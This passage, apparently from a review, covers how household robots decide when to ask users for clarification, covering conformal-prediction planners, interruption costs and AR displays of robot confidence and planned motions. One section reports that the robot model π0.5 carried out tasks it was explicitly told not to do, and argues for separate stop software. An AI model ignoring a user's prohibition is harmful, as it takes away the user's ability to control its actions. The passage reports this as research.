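| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the number of completed sorting tasks, and KnowNo succeeded about as often as Simple Set with fewer questions. KnowNo still asked for help in 46 of its 50 sorting trials. The researchers had deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen should need to ask less often.

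In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the text description of the scene is correct. If the camera software labels the metal bowl as plastic, KnowNo can choose a plan that fits the description but ruins the microwave.

The experiments measured success and the amount of help, but not transparency or workload, so they support only part of the claim by Tsai and colleagues that showing confidence improves transparency and collaboration. They show that a correct answer to a well-timed question prevents many errors, but not how well users understand the question or how they feel about answering it.

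### Why a 90% target says little about the microwave

KnowNo's guarantee is an average over requests like those used for calibration. Suppose that robots in many homes receive 1,000 requests, of which 990 are for drinks and 10 involve a metal bowl and a microwave. A 90% success target allows 100 failures. The robots would meet it if they spilled 100 drinks and got every microwave request right, but also if they spilled 90 drinks and ruined all ten microwaves.

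If a spill takes 2 minutes to clean up and replacing a microwave costs the equivalent of 10 hours' work, the first group loses 200 minutes and the second loses 6,180. A third group could serve every drink perfectly, ruin every microwave, and still have a success rate of 99%.

Raising the target for every request would help with the microwave, but the robot would also ask more questions about drinks. Following the cost rule from the first section, a designer could instead calibrate separately on requests that might end in irreversible damage and set a stricter target for them.

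A stricter guarantee would take many more examples. Ren and colleagues used 400 and wanted to be 99% sure that the guarantee would hold for that particular set, since a designer won't collect a new set before every request. With 400 examples, this means aiming for about 89% to guarantee 85%, and even the most cautious cut-off can guarantee only about 98.9%. Guaranteeing 99.9% would take roughly 4,600 examples, all involving irreversible actions. The researchers labelled 400 single-step examples in an hour and a half, so at that rate the labelling alone would take about 17 hours.

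The examples also have to match the home where the robot works. If the designer calibrates the robot in an office kitchen with plastic and ceramic bowls, the guarantee doesn't carry over to a family that owns mostly metal ones, though the robot might still do well there.

KnowNo also assumes that the user always answers correctly. In the kitchen test, it asked for help with about 67% of requests. If users chose the wrong option 5% of the time, the success rate would fall by about 3 percentage points, lowering an 85% guarantee to about 82%. Mistakes are especially worrying when one of the options is dangerous. A user busy at the stove may answer "the metal one" because it is the bowl they can see, and KnowNo will follow that answer.

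### Better reasoning before the cut-off

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) try to improve the language model's judgement before they apply a cut-off. They tell the model which options were right for a set of example requests and have it write an explanation for each. When a new request arrives, the planner looks up the three most similar examples and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about which options fit the request and are safe. The planner can apply conformal prediction to the resulting scores or use the model's answer directly.

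The comparison of both versions with KnowNo used GPT-4 Turbo and 200 household requests with added safety hazards. The conformal versions had a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, with conformal prediction | Introspective, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked when the request was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
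| Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe option in the set | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Certain of an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The biggest improvement is the drop in needless questions. The percentages are consistent with a test set containing 78 clear requests. If so, KnowNo asked needless questions on about 40 of them, and the introspective planner with conformal prediction did so on about 5.

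For irreversible actions, the most important measure is how often a planner is wrong when it doesn't ask, because the user then has no chance to correct it. When KnowNo didn't ask, it was wrong or overconfident more than a third of the time, even though its overall success rate was almost exactly on target. The overall rate is much better because it also counts as successes all questions that included the right option, assuming the user would pick it.

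The direct version did best on every measure of error, although it has no guarantee. A guarantee sets a minimum for the average success rate, so a planner without one can still perform better, but its designer has less reason to expect the same performance on other requests. The differences in unsafe actions are too small to rank the planners, since 1.0% and 1.5% of 200 requests are two and three cases.

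### How well language models detect ambiguity

A planner also has to distinguish ambiguous commands from ones the robot can't carry out. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to sort commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible ones. The system first estimates whether the model is uncertain about a command. If so, it asks the model whether the command is ambiguous or infeasible, and asks the user a question only if the command is ambiguous. This avoids asking "which window?" when the robot can't clean windows at all.

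In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) argue that a request with several possible interpretations doesn't always call for a question. Their test set contains 1,000 kitchen tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. In one task, the user asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and in "a mug" in the ambiguous one, and the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one.

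Ivanova and colleagues divide the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know. Preferences, such as the choice of mug, make up 42% of the pairs, and the robot should always ask about them. Another 42.5% need only common sense, and it is annoying if a robot asks, for example, whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. A good robot should usually work these out without asking, but the researchers consider an obvious question more acceptable when a mistake could hurt someone.

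The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models to test KnowNo, two other methods based on conformal prediction and two simple baselines. All the methods performed poorly. The researchers conclude that the probabilities a language model gives to its possible answers are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. KnowNo's guarantee still holds when these probabilities are poor, but the robot asks about the wrong requests.

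These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones detect ambiguity. Better models should ask fewer questions about salad and microwave-safe plates, but they would still have to ask about the mug, because *AmbiK* includes no earlier conversations that would show which one the user prefers. A robot that has served the same person for a year could remember that preference.

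### When the robot can't do what the user wants

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever plan it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy drop this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (February 2026). Their system samples ten possible movements from the robot's controller and predicts how each would turn out. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the predicted outcomes in words, and a second one judges which of them fit the request. The second model's options always include "none of the above".

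Conformal prediction again produces a set of candidates. If the set contains one movement, the robot acts, and if it contains several options, the robot asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to guide it through the task and learns from the corrections. Asking what the user wants can't help in that last case, because the robot may already know and still be unable to do it.

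In one test, the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten sampled movements go to the right-hand hole, an ordinary model tends to choose one of them with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. The model then assigns some probability to "none of the above", because the user might be left-handed and no sampled movement goes to the left.

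The researchers calibrated the system on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions and tested it on 40, with a target of 85%. In their results, clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous requests by 15% over an uncalibrated version, although the paper's introduction gives the improvement as 30%. People had to intervene during 6% of the steps in a cup-moving task. The figure was 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. They counted each question as a single step, which probably understates the effort of reading and answering it.

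### Calibrating on whole tasks

A robot can also fail a task even when each of its movements is sensible. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate their system, R2-VLA, on the outcomes of complete tasks. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. R2-VLA adds a predictor that estimates how far the model's next movement will be from an expert's. If the estimate is above a threshold, the expert takes over that movement.

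To choose the threshold, the researchers run the calibration tasks from start to finish with each possible setting and count the failures. They keep a setting only if its failure count would be very unlikely for a robot that fails too often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer accepts a 20% failure rate and a setting fails 10 of 100 calibration tasks. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would have only about a 0.6% chance of doing that well, so the setting looks safe. With 15 failures, that chance is about 13%, and the evidence is too weak. Testing many settings requires a stricter standard, because one of them might pass by luck. R2-VLA uses the passing setting that asks least often.

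In simulation with the robot model π0-FAST, R2-VLA raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0% by asking for help at 49.0% of decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time. R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task group, though the targets for the longest tasks were only 35% or 40%.

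The expert in these tests was another trained controller. A person who had to take over at half of all decision points would almost be operating the robot by hand. R2-VLA also asks for a movement, so it doesn't help the user clarify what they want.

Calibrating on whole tasks catches failures that KnowNo misses, such as a bowl that slips on the way to the microwave. But Liu and colleagues count each task as a success or a failure, so a spilled drink counts as much as a ruined microwave. The general theory they build on allows any loss between 0 and 1, so a designer could give the spill a loss of 0.01 and the ruined microwave a loss of 1. The designer would need a different test for choosing the threshold, because theirs works only for pass-or-fail outcomes. The designer would also need a good simulator, because calibrating with real microwaves would ruin some of them.

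### What too many questions cost

A question takes time and can annoy the user. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students walk to one of four stations while remembering ten words. A robot fetched the coloured pen they needed there and asked on the way where they were going. Each student completed one trial without a question and 15 with one, giving 450 trials with questions.

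The questions hardly affected the students' memory. They recalled 75.3% of the words without a question and between 74.9% and 75.8% with one, depending on the type of question, its timing and the robot's distance. But they rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. The open question "What station are you going to?" also made the robot significantly more distracting than no question did, while yes-or-no questions did not. This modestly supports offering users candidates instead of asking what they want.

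The trial without a question always came first, so the students may have been fresher or more patient then. A hidden operator also made sure the robot brought the right pen whatever the student answered. The students therefore had to answer the robot's questions but never saw one prevent a mistake. Users may accept questions more readily when they can see the benefit, as the ratings in the headset experiment suggest.

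*TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) cites the pen study as a reason to interrupt selectively. Its system watches people assemble a puzzle and warns them when a piece seems to be heading for the wrong place. People made fewer mistakes with these warnings than with no feedback or with warnings given after they had placed the piece.

People don't often ask each other for clarification. Ivanova and colleagues cite research that puts clarifications at about 11% of exchanges when one person is following another's instructions, and at 4% in ordinary conversation. KnowNo asked for help in 92% of sorting trials, but that figure isn't directly comparable, because each trial had several steps and many were ambiguous by design. However, in the test by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo asked questions about half of all clear requests. If a household robot did the same, its owner would soon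 start answering without listening.

### Why saying "don't" may not stop the robot

When KnowNo asks a question, the user can halt the robot because planning is separate from movement, so ordinary software can withhold the command. Vision-language-action models go directly from instruction to movement. If the user's "no" is only another instruction to such a model, the robot will stop only if the model interprets it correctly.

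In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, instructions of the form "do not" followed by the name of a task. The model completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%), compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. The difference is only three trials, which is too small to show that forbidding a task makes the robot better at it.

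The instruction does reach the model, since the researchers could tell from its internal activity, with over 99% accuracy, what type of prompt it had received. They conclude that the model relies on the instruction mainly when the scene leaves the goal unclear. An instruction that forbids a task also names the same objects as one that requests it, so the model may respond to the words "bowl" and "microwave" and ignore the negation.

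Giving π0.5 no instruction doesn't reliably stop it either. With an empty prompt, it still completed 55.0% of the tasks in one group and 31.6% in another, because the scene suggested what to do. If a consent system only withholds the instruction until the user says yes, the robot could start before the user agrees, so the system has to block the movement commands themselves.

The negation test used instructions given before the robot started, so it doesn't show how π0.5 would respond to "stop" halfway through a movement. Relying on the model to stop would still be unwise. A separate program can listen for "stop", or read a button, and cut off the movement commands whatever the model produces. The user's ability to stop the robot then depends on simple software that engineers can test thoroughly, although they also have to decide what the arm should do if it is holding a pan of hot oil when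 it stops.

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) shows that separate software can pause a robot model without retraining it. The monitor compares the model's internal state with its states during successful runs and can halt execution when the difference is too large. But it looks for abnormal situations, and a robot smoothly carrying a metal bowl to the microwave may look normal.

Enforcing a lasting prohibition, such as "never put metal in the microwave", takes more than a stop command, because something outside the model has to recognise the forbidden action before it happens. That is difficult when the model outputs a stream of joint movements. The system by Yuan and colleagues describes the predicted outcome of each movement in words before the robot acts. A separate program could check those descriptions against the user's prohibitions and block any match. This would work only if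 the prediction is right and the description includes the relevant detail, such as that a bowl is metal.

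## How to draw several candidates and a confidence level in the user's view

When KnowNo is unsure, it lists its options in a sentence, and the user has to match each phrase to an object on the counter. That is easy with a plastic bowl and a metal one, but with five similar jars, finding the one "third from the left, behind the kettle" could take longer than fetching it. An augmented-reality headset can instead draw a mark on each jar. The fetching experiments each used one style of highlight, so they don't show how the mark should look, but Tsai and colleagues compared 25 styles.

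### Three kinds of marker and four placements

Their simplest marker, the "certain" pointer, shows only the system's first choice. It looks the same whether the system is 55% or 99% confident, so the name is misleading. "Identity" pointers mark every candidate with a different colour or text label, so that the user can say "the pink one", but they don't show which candidate the system ranks first. "Level" pointers show the confidence in each candidate through size, opacity, shades of colour or a percentage. With the three cups from the first section, a level pointer could print 80% by the red cup, 15% by the blue and 5% by the white.

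The researchers searched publications on interaction and visualisation from 1990 to 2025 to find out how other designers had drawn such marks. They screened 721 papers and kept 120, which contained 220 techniques. Almost all of the techniques used one of four placements.

| Placement | On a cup | Techniques in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | A mark or label beside the cup | 36 |
| Inside | A mark or label on the cup | 58 |
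| Outline | A line around the cup's edge | 40 |
| Fill | A colour over the whole cup | 86 |

Colour was by far the most common way to tell marks apart or grade them, followed by size, opacity and text. The researchers combined these with the placements to get 4 "certain", 10 "identity" and 11 "level" pointers. They left out combinations that make no sense, such as an outline that is also a percentage, and blinking or animated marks, which they considered too distracting for someone walking down a street.

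### Counting the marked objects

In the first experiment, 60 people watched mock-up videos of four real scenes. Two were distant views, one with a few targets around a tower and one with many tennis courts. The other two were close-up views, one with a few paintings and one with a crowded row of books. The camera shook slightly to imitate walking. Participants counted the marked objects in each of 56 videos, then rated the marks from 1 to 7 on qualities such as how much they liked the marks and how little the marks hid the object.

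The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d* for paired comparisons, which is the average difference between two designs divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62% of people show a difference in the same direction as the average, and a *d* of 1.7 means that about 96% do.

For a single marked object, people liked outlines best in all four scenes. Marks beside the object came second, well ahead of marks inside it (*d* = 0.93) and fills (*d* = 0.96). Inside marks and fills were the least popular, although they make up 65% of the techniques in the survey.

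With several identity pointers, outlines still had the highest preference ratings, but their lead over outside marks shrank to 0.32. Ratings for outlines were 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on the bookshelf than in the other scenes, probably because the outlines of neighbouring books are hard to separate. Ratings for outside marks dropped by about a point at the tennis courts, where some participants couldn't tell which court a mark belonged to.

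People slightly preferred colours to text labels (*d* = 0.26), and several said that colours were quicker to recognise. But when all the marks were the same green, they counted faster (*d* = 0.46 against either colours or labels) and found the task easier.

The evidence that uniform marks also improve counting accuracy is weaker than Tsai and colleagues conclude. They report significantly better accuracy and recommend uniform marks for a first, rough selection, but the advantage over colours was small (*d* = 0.29) and reached only *p* < .1. Labels had a much larger reported advantage over colours (*d* = 0.72), which is hard to reconcile with an overall test of the three styles that only just reached significance. The paper also contradicts itself on placement, reporting in one paragraph that outlines produced fewer counting errors than outside marks and in the next that they produced more.

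### Grading the marks by confidence

The second experiment tested level pointers with 40 people, who each watched 36 videos. Participants again counted the marked objects, and also clicked on the ones with the most and least certain marks. The researchers had dropped fills after the first experiment, and they used inside marks only in the two distant scenes.

To choose the strength of each mark, they used Stevens's power law, which relates a mark's physical strength *I* to its perceived strength:

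perceived strength = *k* × *I*^*a*

They set *a* to 1 for size, so a mark has to double in size to look twice as strong. They set *a* to 1.7 for opacity, so a mark has to be only about 1.5 times as opaque to look twice as strong. In each video, they gave the top candidate the strongest mark and the bottom candidate the weakest visible one, and spaced the others evenly between them.

Even with this adjustment, opacity was the worst style for conveying confidence. The table gives the size of each difference from opacity.

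| Compared with opacity | Fewer counting errors | Fewer errors finding the least certain | Liked more | Hid the object more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1.74 | 1.87 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Size | 1.46 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Colour | 1.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

Percentages were the easiest to read, followed by size, but percentages may have had an unfair advantage because they never appeared on outlines, the worst placement for graded marks. Percentages and size also hid the most of the object, and one participant found percentages "easy to understand but distracting". Colour looks like a reasonable compromise because it avoided most of the counting errors made with opacity and hid only a little more of the object than opacity did.

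People preferred outside marks to outlines (*d* = 0.73), found their grading more logical (0.94) and made smaller counting errors with them (0.84). On the bookshelf, people's counts were off by about 0.4 more objects per video with outlines. The researchers suggest that a thin line leaves little area to show a change of strength. Outside marks also hid the object least, so choosing a placement, unlike choosing a style, didn't require trading clarity against visibility.

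Neither placement nor style made a significant difference to finding the most certain target. That target is the one the robot intends to pick up, so the user can probably confirm a correct choice with any of these designs. But if the robot is wrong, the user has to find a candidate with a weaker mark. Opacity fails here because the cup the user wants may have the faintest mark.

The way the researchers scaled the marks also hides how confident the robot is. If its belief across three cups is 95%, 3% and 2%, or 40%, 35% and 25%, the first cup gets the largest mark and the last cup the smallest. The user therefore sees much the same picture whether the robot is almost certain or close to guessing. A designer could make size proportional to confidence instead, but a 3% mark would then be too small to notice next to a 95% one. Written percentages avoid this problem because "3%" can be as large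 as "95%".

A percentage can also change how people react to the machine. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes an experiment in which an automated vehicle showed pedestrians its confidence as text. The pedestrians trusted the vehicle more when the displayed confidence was high and questioned its decisions when it was low. That doubt would be useful before a robot rinses out a cup of paint, if the low figure is accurate.

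### Why opacity did better in a car

Opacity did much better in earlier research on driving. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, showed 46 people pictures of a road with graphics for the car's uncertainty drawn over it. For one group, a large overlay on the lane represented uncertainty about steering. For the other, narrower bars across the road represented uncertainty about braking and accelerating. Participants sorted three strengths of each graphic by urgency, then rated from 0 to 100 how suitable it was.

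Hue, which ran from blue through purple to red, came first with averages of 83 for the lane and 79 for the bars. Transparency came second for the lane, with an average of 68, and was level with flashing for the bars, with an average of 59. Transparency beat size, the reverse of the result with pointers.

Tsai and colleagues attribute the conflict to the task and the scale of the graphics, since a change in opacity is easier to see across a whole lane than on a small pointer. The driving data fit this explanation fairly well. People significantly preferred transparency to size for the lane (*p* = .012), but not for the bars. They also sorted transparency more consistently than size on the lane (0.91 against 0.75 out of 1), but slightly less consistently on the bars (0.87 against 0.91).

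The tasks also differed. The driving study showed the three strengths side by side in separate pictures, so nobody had to find a faint mark in a cluttered scene. When opacity was used for the pointers, many errors happened because faint marks were hard to find, and they would also be hard to find on a kitchen counter.

Kunze and colleagues asked participants about urgency because people in their pilot studies struggled with the concepts of uncertainty and reliability. Participants sorted size, lightness, saturation and sharpness in the opposite order to people in an earlier study of uncertainty on maps, presumably because a big, vivid mark looks urgent. On a pointer, a big mark means high confidence, so a user familiar with warning displays could mistake the largest mark for the strongest warning about an object. Text such as "80% sure" would be harder to misread.

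### The plant and the drawer

Tsai and colleagues imagine two robot scenes, the plant beside the pot and the tool in the drawer, and use different markers in each. The labelled outlines for the plant also vary in opacity to show the robot's confidence. This design combines the placement and the style that conveyed confidence worst in the second experiment.

That hardly matters here, because the user knows which place they meant and only has to read its label. These marks also cover empty space instead of an object, so they hide less. People disliked fills on books and paintings, but a fill might work well for showing where a plant would go. The experiments marked only objects, so they didn't test this.

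In the drawer scene, the robot draws larger marks on the tools it is more confident about. When the largest mark is on the wrong tool, the differences in size show the user which way to move their gaze.

A large mark also attracts the user's gaze, which could mislead the robot. Suppose the robot gives 60% to the wrong tool and 40% to the right one, and the user glances at the larger mark to see what it marks. In the gaze model from the headset experiment, one reading aimed exactly at one of two neighbouring objects multiplied that object's odds by about 23. An equally informative glance would raise the robot's belief in the wrong tool from 60% to 97%. The robot should therefore ignore the first look after the marks appear, or wait until the user's gaze has settled.

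The robot's actions in both scenes are also easy to undo, since it can move the plant or put the tool back. Neither scene illustrates the suggestion that a robot should show its confidence before actions with serious or irreversible consequences.

### From mock-up videos to a working system

The participants who counted books and tennis courts had no object of their own in mind, so they could judge which mark was strongest but not whether it was on the wrong thing. The experiments therefore measure one part of transparency, how accurately people read a display, using performance as well as ratings. They don't estimate how often a user would catch a robot's mistake, which the cost rule in the first section depends on.

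The participants watched a screen instead of wearing a headset. They did not select an object for a robot to act on, and a wrong count had no consequences. Tsai and colleagues expect bright light to weaken colour and opacity on see-through glasses, which would increase the advantage of text and size. They also assumed that every candidate was in view. A user who asks for a cup by voice while facing the fridge cannot see marks on the table behind them.

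The researchers assigned the confidence levels themselves instead of computing them from ambiguous input. A percentage from a badly calibrated robot would be as easy to read as one from a well-calibrated robot, but more misleading.

*A Bit of Clarification* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a working AR system that computes probabilities for each target and action from the user's gaze, speech and gestures. If no candidate is likely enough, the system uses sound and graphics to guide the user towards one clarifying input. In free-form trials, its first choice was what the user intended 53.1% of the time, and its candidate set contained the right choice 83.3% of the time. Displaying all the candidates instead of only the first would therefore show the right one in about 30 more trials out of 100, but would still leave it out in about 17.

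Participants resolved the ambiguity with one more input in 82.8% of trials. This is encouraging for explicit disambiguation, but that system didn't control a robot either.

The closest evidence on actions that are hard to undo comes from surgery. In *Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance* (2026), Acherki, Nigay and colleagues tested four ways of showing an AR system's uncertainty about the position of a surgical instrument. Twenty-four non-professionals and then four surgeons used them in a drilling task. Showing the uncertainty improved drilling accuracy by 24% but increased the time taken by 76%.

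That extra time could easily be worthwhile when drilling into bone, but rarely when fetching a spanner. The person held the drill in this task, so the display helped them guide their own hand, whereas a robot's user would have to notice the problem and then get the robot to change course. The uncertainty in this task was also about where the tool was, while the pointers show uncertainty about which object the user means.

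### Matching the marker to the correction

If the user will correct the robot by voice, each candidate needs a name that is easy to say. Tsai and colleagues chose yellow, pink, orange and blue partly because people can name them easily. Colours can be ambiguous when the objects are coloured too. If the robot puts a blue mark on a white cup and there is also a blue cup, it can't tell which one the user means by "the blue one". Numbers are safer in that case, and the Lego system used them for identical blocks. Showing confidence is less important here, because the user can say "two" without knowing that the robot gave that candidate only 15%.

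A gaze correction needs graded marks, preferably varying in size and placed beside the objects. In a crowded drawer, marks beside the tools also leave them visible, so the user can tell the spanner from the pliers. For distant objects packed closely together, such as the tennis courts, marks inside the objects are probably better because the user can see which object each mark belongs to.

With a veto, the user has only a few seconds to see what the robot is about to take. One outline around that object is probably best, since people preferred outlines for a single target and the user doesn't need to compare several marks. A percentage beside it could prompt the user to look more carefully. If the user stops the robot, it can number the other candidates and ask which one they want. Tsai and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, starting with one marked target and showing the full set after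 the user responds.

They also advise using more obtrusive marks when missing a target would have serious consequences, as in driving. With the cups of paint, a fill could cover the shade the user needs to check. Flashing the outline would attract attention without hiding the paint. The pointer study excluded blinking because of the risk to people on the move, but flashing was among the better-rated graphics in the driving study. The distraction is also less dangerous for a user standing at a kitchen counter.

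None of this helps if the user is looking elsewhere. A headset tracks which way the wearer's head is turned, so the robot could start its three-second countdown only when the outline is in view. If that never happens, the robot should not touch the paint.

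## Previews of a robot's grasp and path

A marker shows which cup the robot has chosen, but the robot can still grasp that cup in the wrong place or knock over the kettle on the way. A preview shows how the robot plans to move. For example, a headset can draw a see-through gripper where the real one will close, or a trail of future arm positions across the table. The previews in this section show one plan, without probabilities.

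Unlike a confidence percentage, a preview can expose an error that the robot hasn't detected. Suppose the camera software places a cup 10 centimetres to the left of its true position and the robot assigns that estimate 99% confidence. A robot that asks the user only when its confidence is low would go ahead. If a headset outlines the cup at the estimated position, the user sees an empty outline next to the real cup.

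The user can catch an error in the robot's estimate of the cup's position because they can see the cup without relying on the robot's camera. But the drawing doesn't show how hard the gripper will squeeze.

### Handing a cube to a robot that misjudges its position

In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021), Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues had 16 people hand an 8-centimetre cube to a robot arm. A HoloLens 2 headset drew a wireframe cube at the real cube's estimated position and a faint gripper at the planned grasp. Printed markers on the cube let the robot locate it accurately, so the researchers could add errors of a known size. In half the conditions, they shifted the robot's estimate by about 10 centimetres and tilted it by about 10 degrees around each axis.

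Each participant worked with and without the drawing, and with and without the added error. They wore the headset throughout, so its weight can't explain the differences. After each condition, they answered five questions, each on a different topic. Each column in the table averages over the other factor, so the "drawing" column includes handovers with and without added errors.

| Rating (1–5) | No drawing | Drawing | No added error | Added error |
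|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot contributed to fluency | 3.16 | 3.56 | 3.81 | 2.91 |
| Trust | 3.06 | 3.94 | 3.69 | 3.31 |
| Understood the robot's goals | 3.59 | 4.50 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Felt safe | 3.78 | 4.31 | 4.06 | 4.03 |
| Mental load (lower is better) | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.66 | 2.09 |

The drawing significantly improved every rating except fluency. The largest gain was in how well people said they understood the robot's goals, this study's measure of transparency. The added errors significantly reduced fluency and increased mental load, but had no significant effect on the other three ratings.

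Participants repeated each condition until they had completed three handovers, which gives 48 successes per condition. When the error was added, the robot failed to grasp the cube 10 times without the drawing and 4 times with it. When no error was added, it failed 4 times either way. This fits the idea that the drawing helps people deal with errors, but the numbers are small. Comparing 10 failures in 58 attempts with 4 in 52 gives a *p*-value of about .13 on a simple test of proportions.

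It is also unclear whether the drawing improved people's ratings more when the robot was wrong. The main analysis showed no significant interaction between drawing and error for any question. A separate test showed a larger benefit for fluency and safety when the robot was wrong, but the safety result is borderline. Newbury and colleagues report *p* = .037, while their test statistic of 3.767 would normally give about .052. People also always did the condition with errors second, after they had already practised.

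### Adapting to the error or correcting it

Participants could see the robot's mistake but couldn't correct it. The drawing followed the cube until the user started the handover with a voice command. The robot then stopped updating its plan and moved in a straight line to the planned grasp, even if the cube was somewhere else. The user had to move the cube into the gripper, and only the experimenter could stop the arm.

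People who saw the drawing tended to move their hand to the right spot early and then hold still. Without it, they kept adjusting as the arm approached, which probably explains the higher mental load. Adapting to the robot in this way depends on the user holding the object. If the robot is reaching for a cup on the table, the user would have to slide the cup under the gripper to make up for its mistake. If it is about to pour boiling water beside the cup, the user should stop it instead. Newbury and colleagues suggest that a later version could let people move the planned grasp with hand gestures.

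In *Happily Error After*, Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) let users correct a robot's model of the scene. A hammer, a screwdriver and a banana lay on a table, and the researchers made the robot miss one of them in every trial. The 56 participants compared the virtual scene, which contained two objects, with a live camera view of all three. They added the missing object and watched a virtual robot rehearse picking it up before telling the real robot to make the same movement.

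Participants used both a virtual-reality headset and an ordinary screen. They placed the missing object with about the same accuracy on each but strongly preferred the headset. Corrections were slow at first. In the practice trial, adding the object and asking the virtual robot to pick it up took about two and a half minutes on the screen and three and a half in the headset.

Because every trial contained a missing object, the experiment doesn't show how often people would notice one they weren't looking for. Many participants also needlessly moved objects that the robot had already detected, which could turn a good estimate into a bad one. The virtual objects didn't look exactly like the real ones, so it was hard to tell an error from a harmless difference.

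### Judging whether an arm will hit something

A preview of a path is harder for the user to judge, because they have to imagine a moving arm among solid objects. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can do this by having 32 people judge whether each of 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table.

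The headset drew the future arm positions over the real table. The monitor showed the same positions in a 3D scene captured by a depth camera, and participants rotated the view with a mouse. Without a display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

| Display | Accuracy | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Mean time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 11.95 s |
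| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.39 s |
| None | 60% | 0.82 | Not comparable |

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish colliding paths from safe ones, correcting for any tendency to answer "collision" too readily. People had significantly higher accuracy and sensitivity with the headset than with either alternative. They were also significantly faster with the headset than with the monitor, taking 38% less time. The paper reports a 62% decrease, apparently because it divides the time saved by the headset's time instead of the monitor's.

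The monitor was not significantly better than having no display, and participants found it awkward to steer the view with a mouse. A monitor also shows the robot's plan in the scene captured by a robot's sensor, so if the sensor misses a block, the user may see a clear path. With a headset, the user can compare the plan with the real block.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one path in four. If they were right 76% of the time for both safe and dangerous paths, and 5 paths in every 100 would cause a collision, they would stop about 4 of the 5 dangerous movements and about 23 of the 95 safe ones. Those needless stops are tolerable if stopping only makes the robot plan again and a collision would break something valuable, but they would be a nuisance if the robot were just moving Lego blocks.

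The robot should check for collisions with objects it knows about before it shows the user anything. The user's judgement is most valuable for objects the robot hasn't detected, such as a glass.

### Handovers in which the robot also adapts

The robot in the cube experiment followed a fixed plan, so the user had to do all the adjusting. In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (Faris, Tadeja and Forni, 2025), a Meta Quest 3 headset tracks the user's hand, sends its position to the robot, and shows the user where the robot expects to grasp the object. Simulated springs pull the gripper towards the object, so the robot's movement and the displayed grasp both follow the user's hand.

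Sixteen people handed a cardboard box to a robot under four conditions, with a fast or a slower robot and with or without the drawing. The slower robot needed the user to bring the box closer. The fast robot with the drawing succeeded in 98% of handovers and took 4.9 seconds on average. Success was high in all four conditions. The fast robot was significantly faster, but the researchers found no other significant differences, including in workload, usability or how absorbed people felt.

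Faris and colleagues didn't add errors to the robot's estimates, which may explain why the drawing made less difference than in the earlier study. If the robot corrects its own aim, the user has few mistakes to catch. Ten participants preferred having the drawing, and some said knowing the expected position gave them confidence. The other six found that the drawing distracted them from the real robot.

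### Where the user's attention goes

Distraction matters because the user also has to watch the room. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), 30 people carried out a mock search-and-rescue task with a robot dog in a cluttered room. Half wore augmented-reality glasses, which drew the robot's path on the floor up to 4.5 metres ahead. The other half had the same information on a phone map. The researchers froze the task three times, blanked the glasses and asked participants what was happening around them and what would happen next. These questions test transparency more directly than a rating does.

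The glasses helped people perceive the robot. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where it was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. But the people with glasses were no better at working out what the robot's movement meant or where it would go next, although its path was displayed on the floor in front of them. They were also no better at noticing hazards, such as a remote-controlled car that crossed their path.

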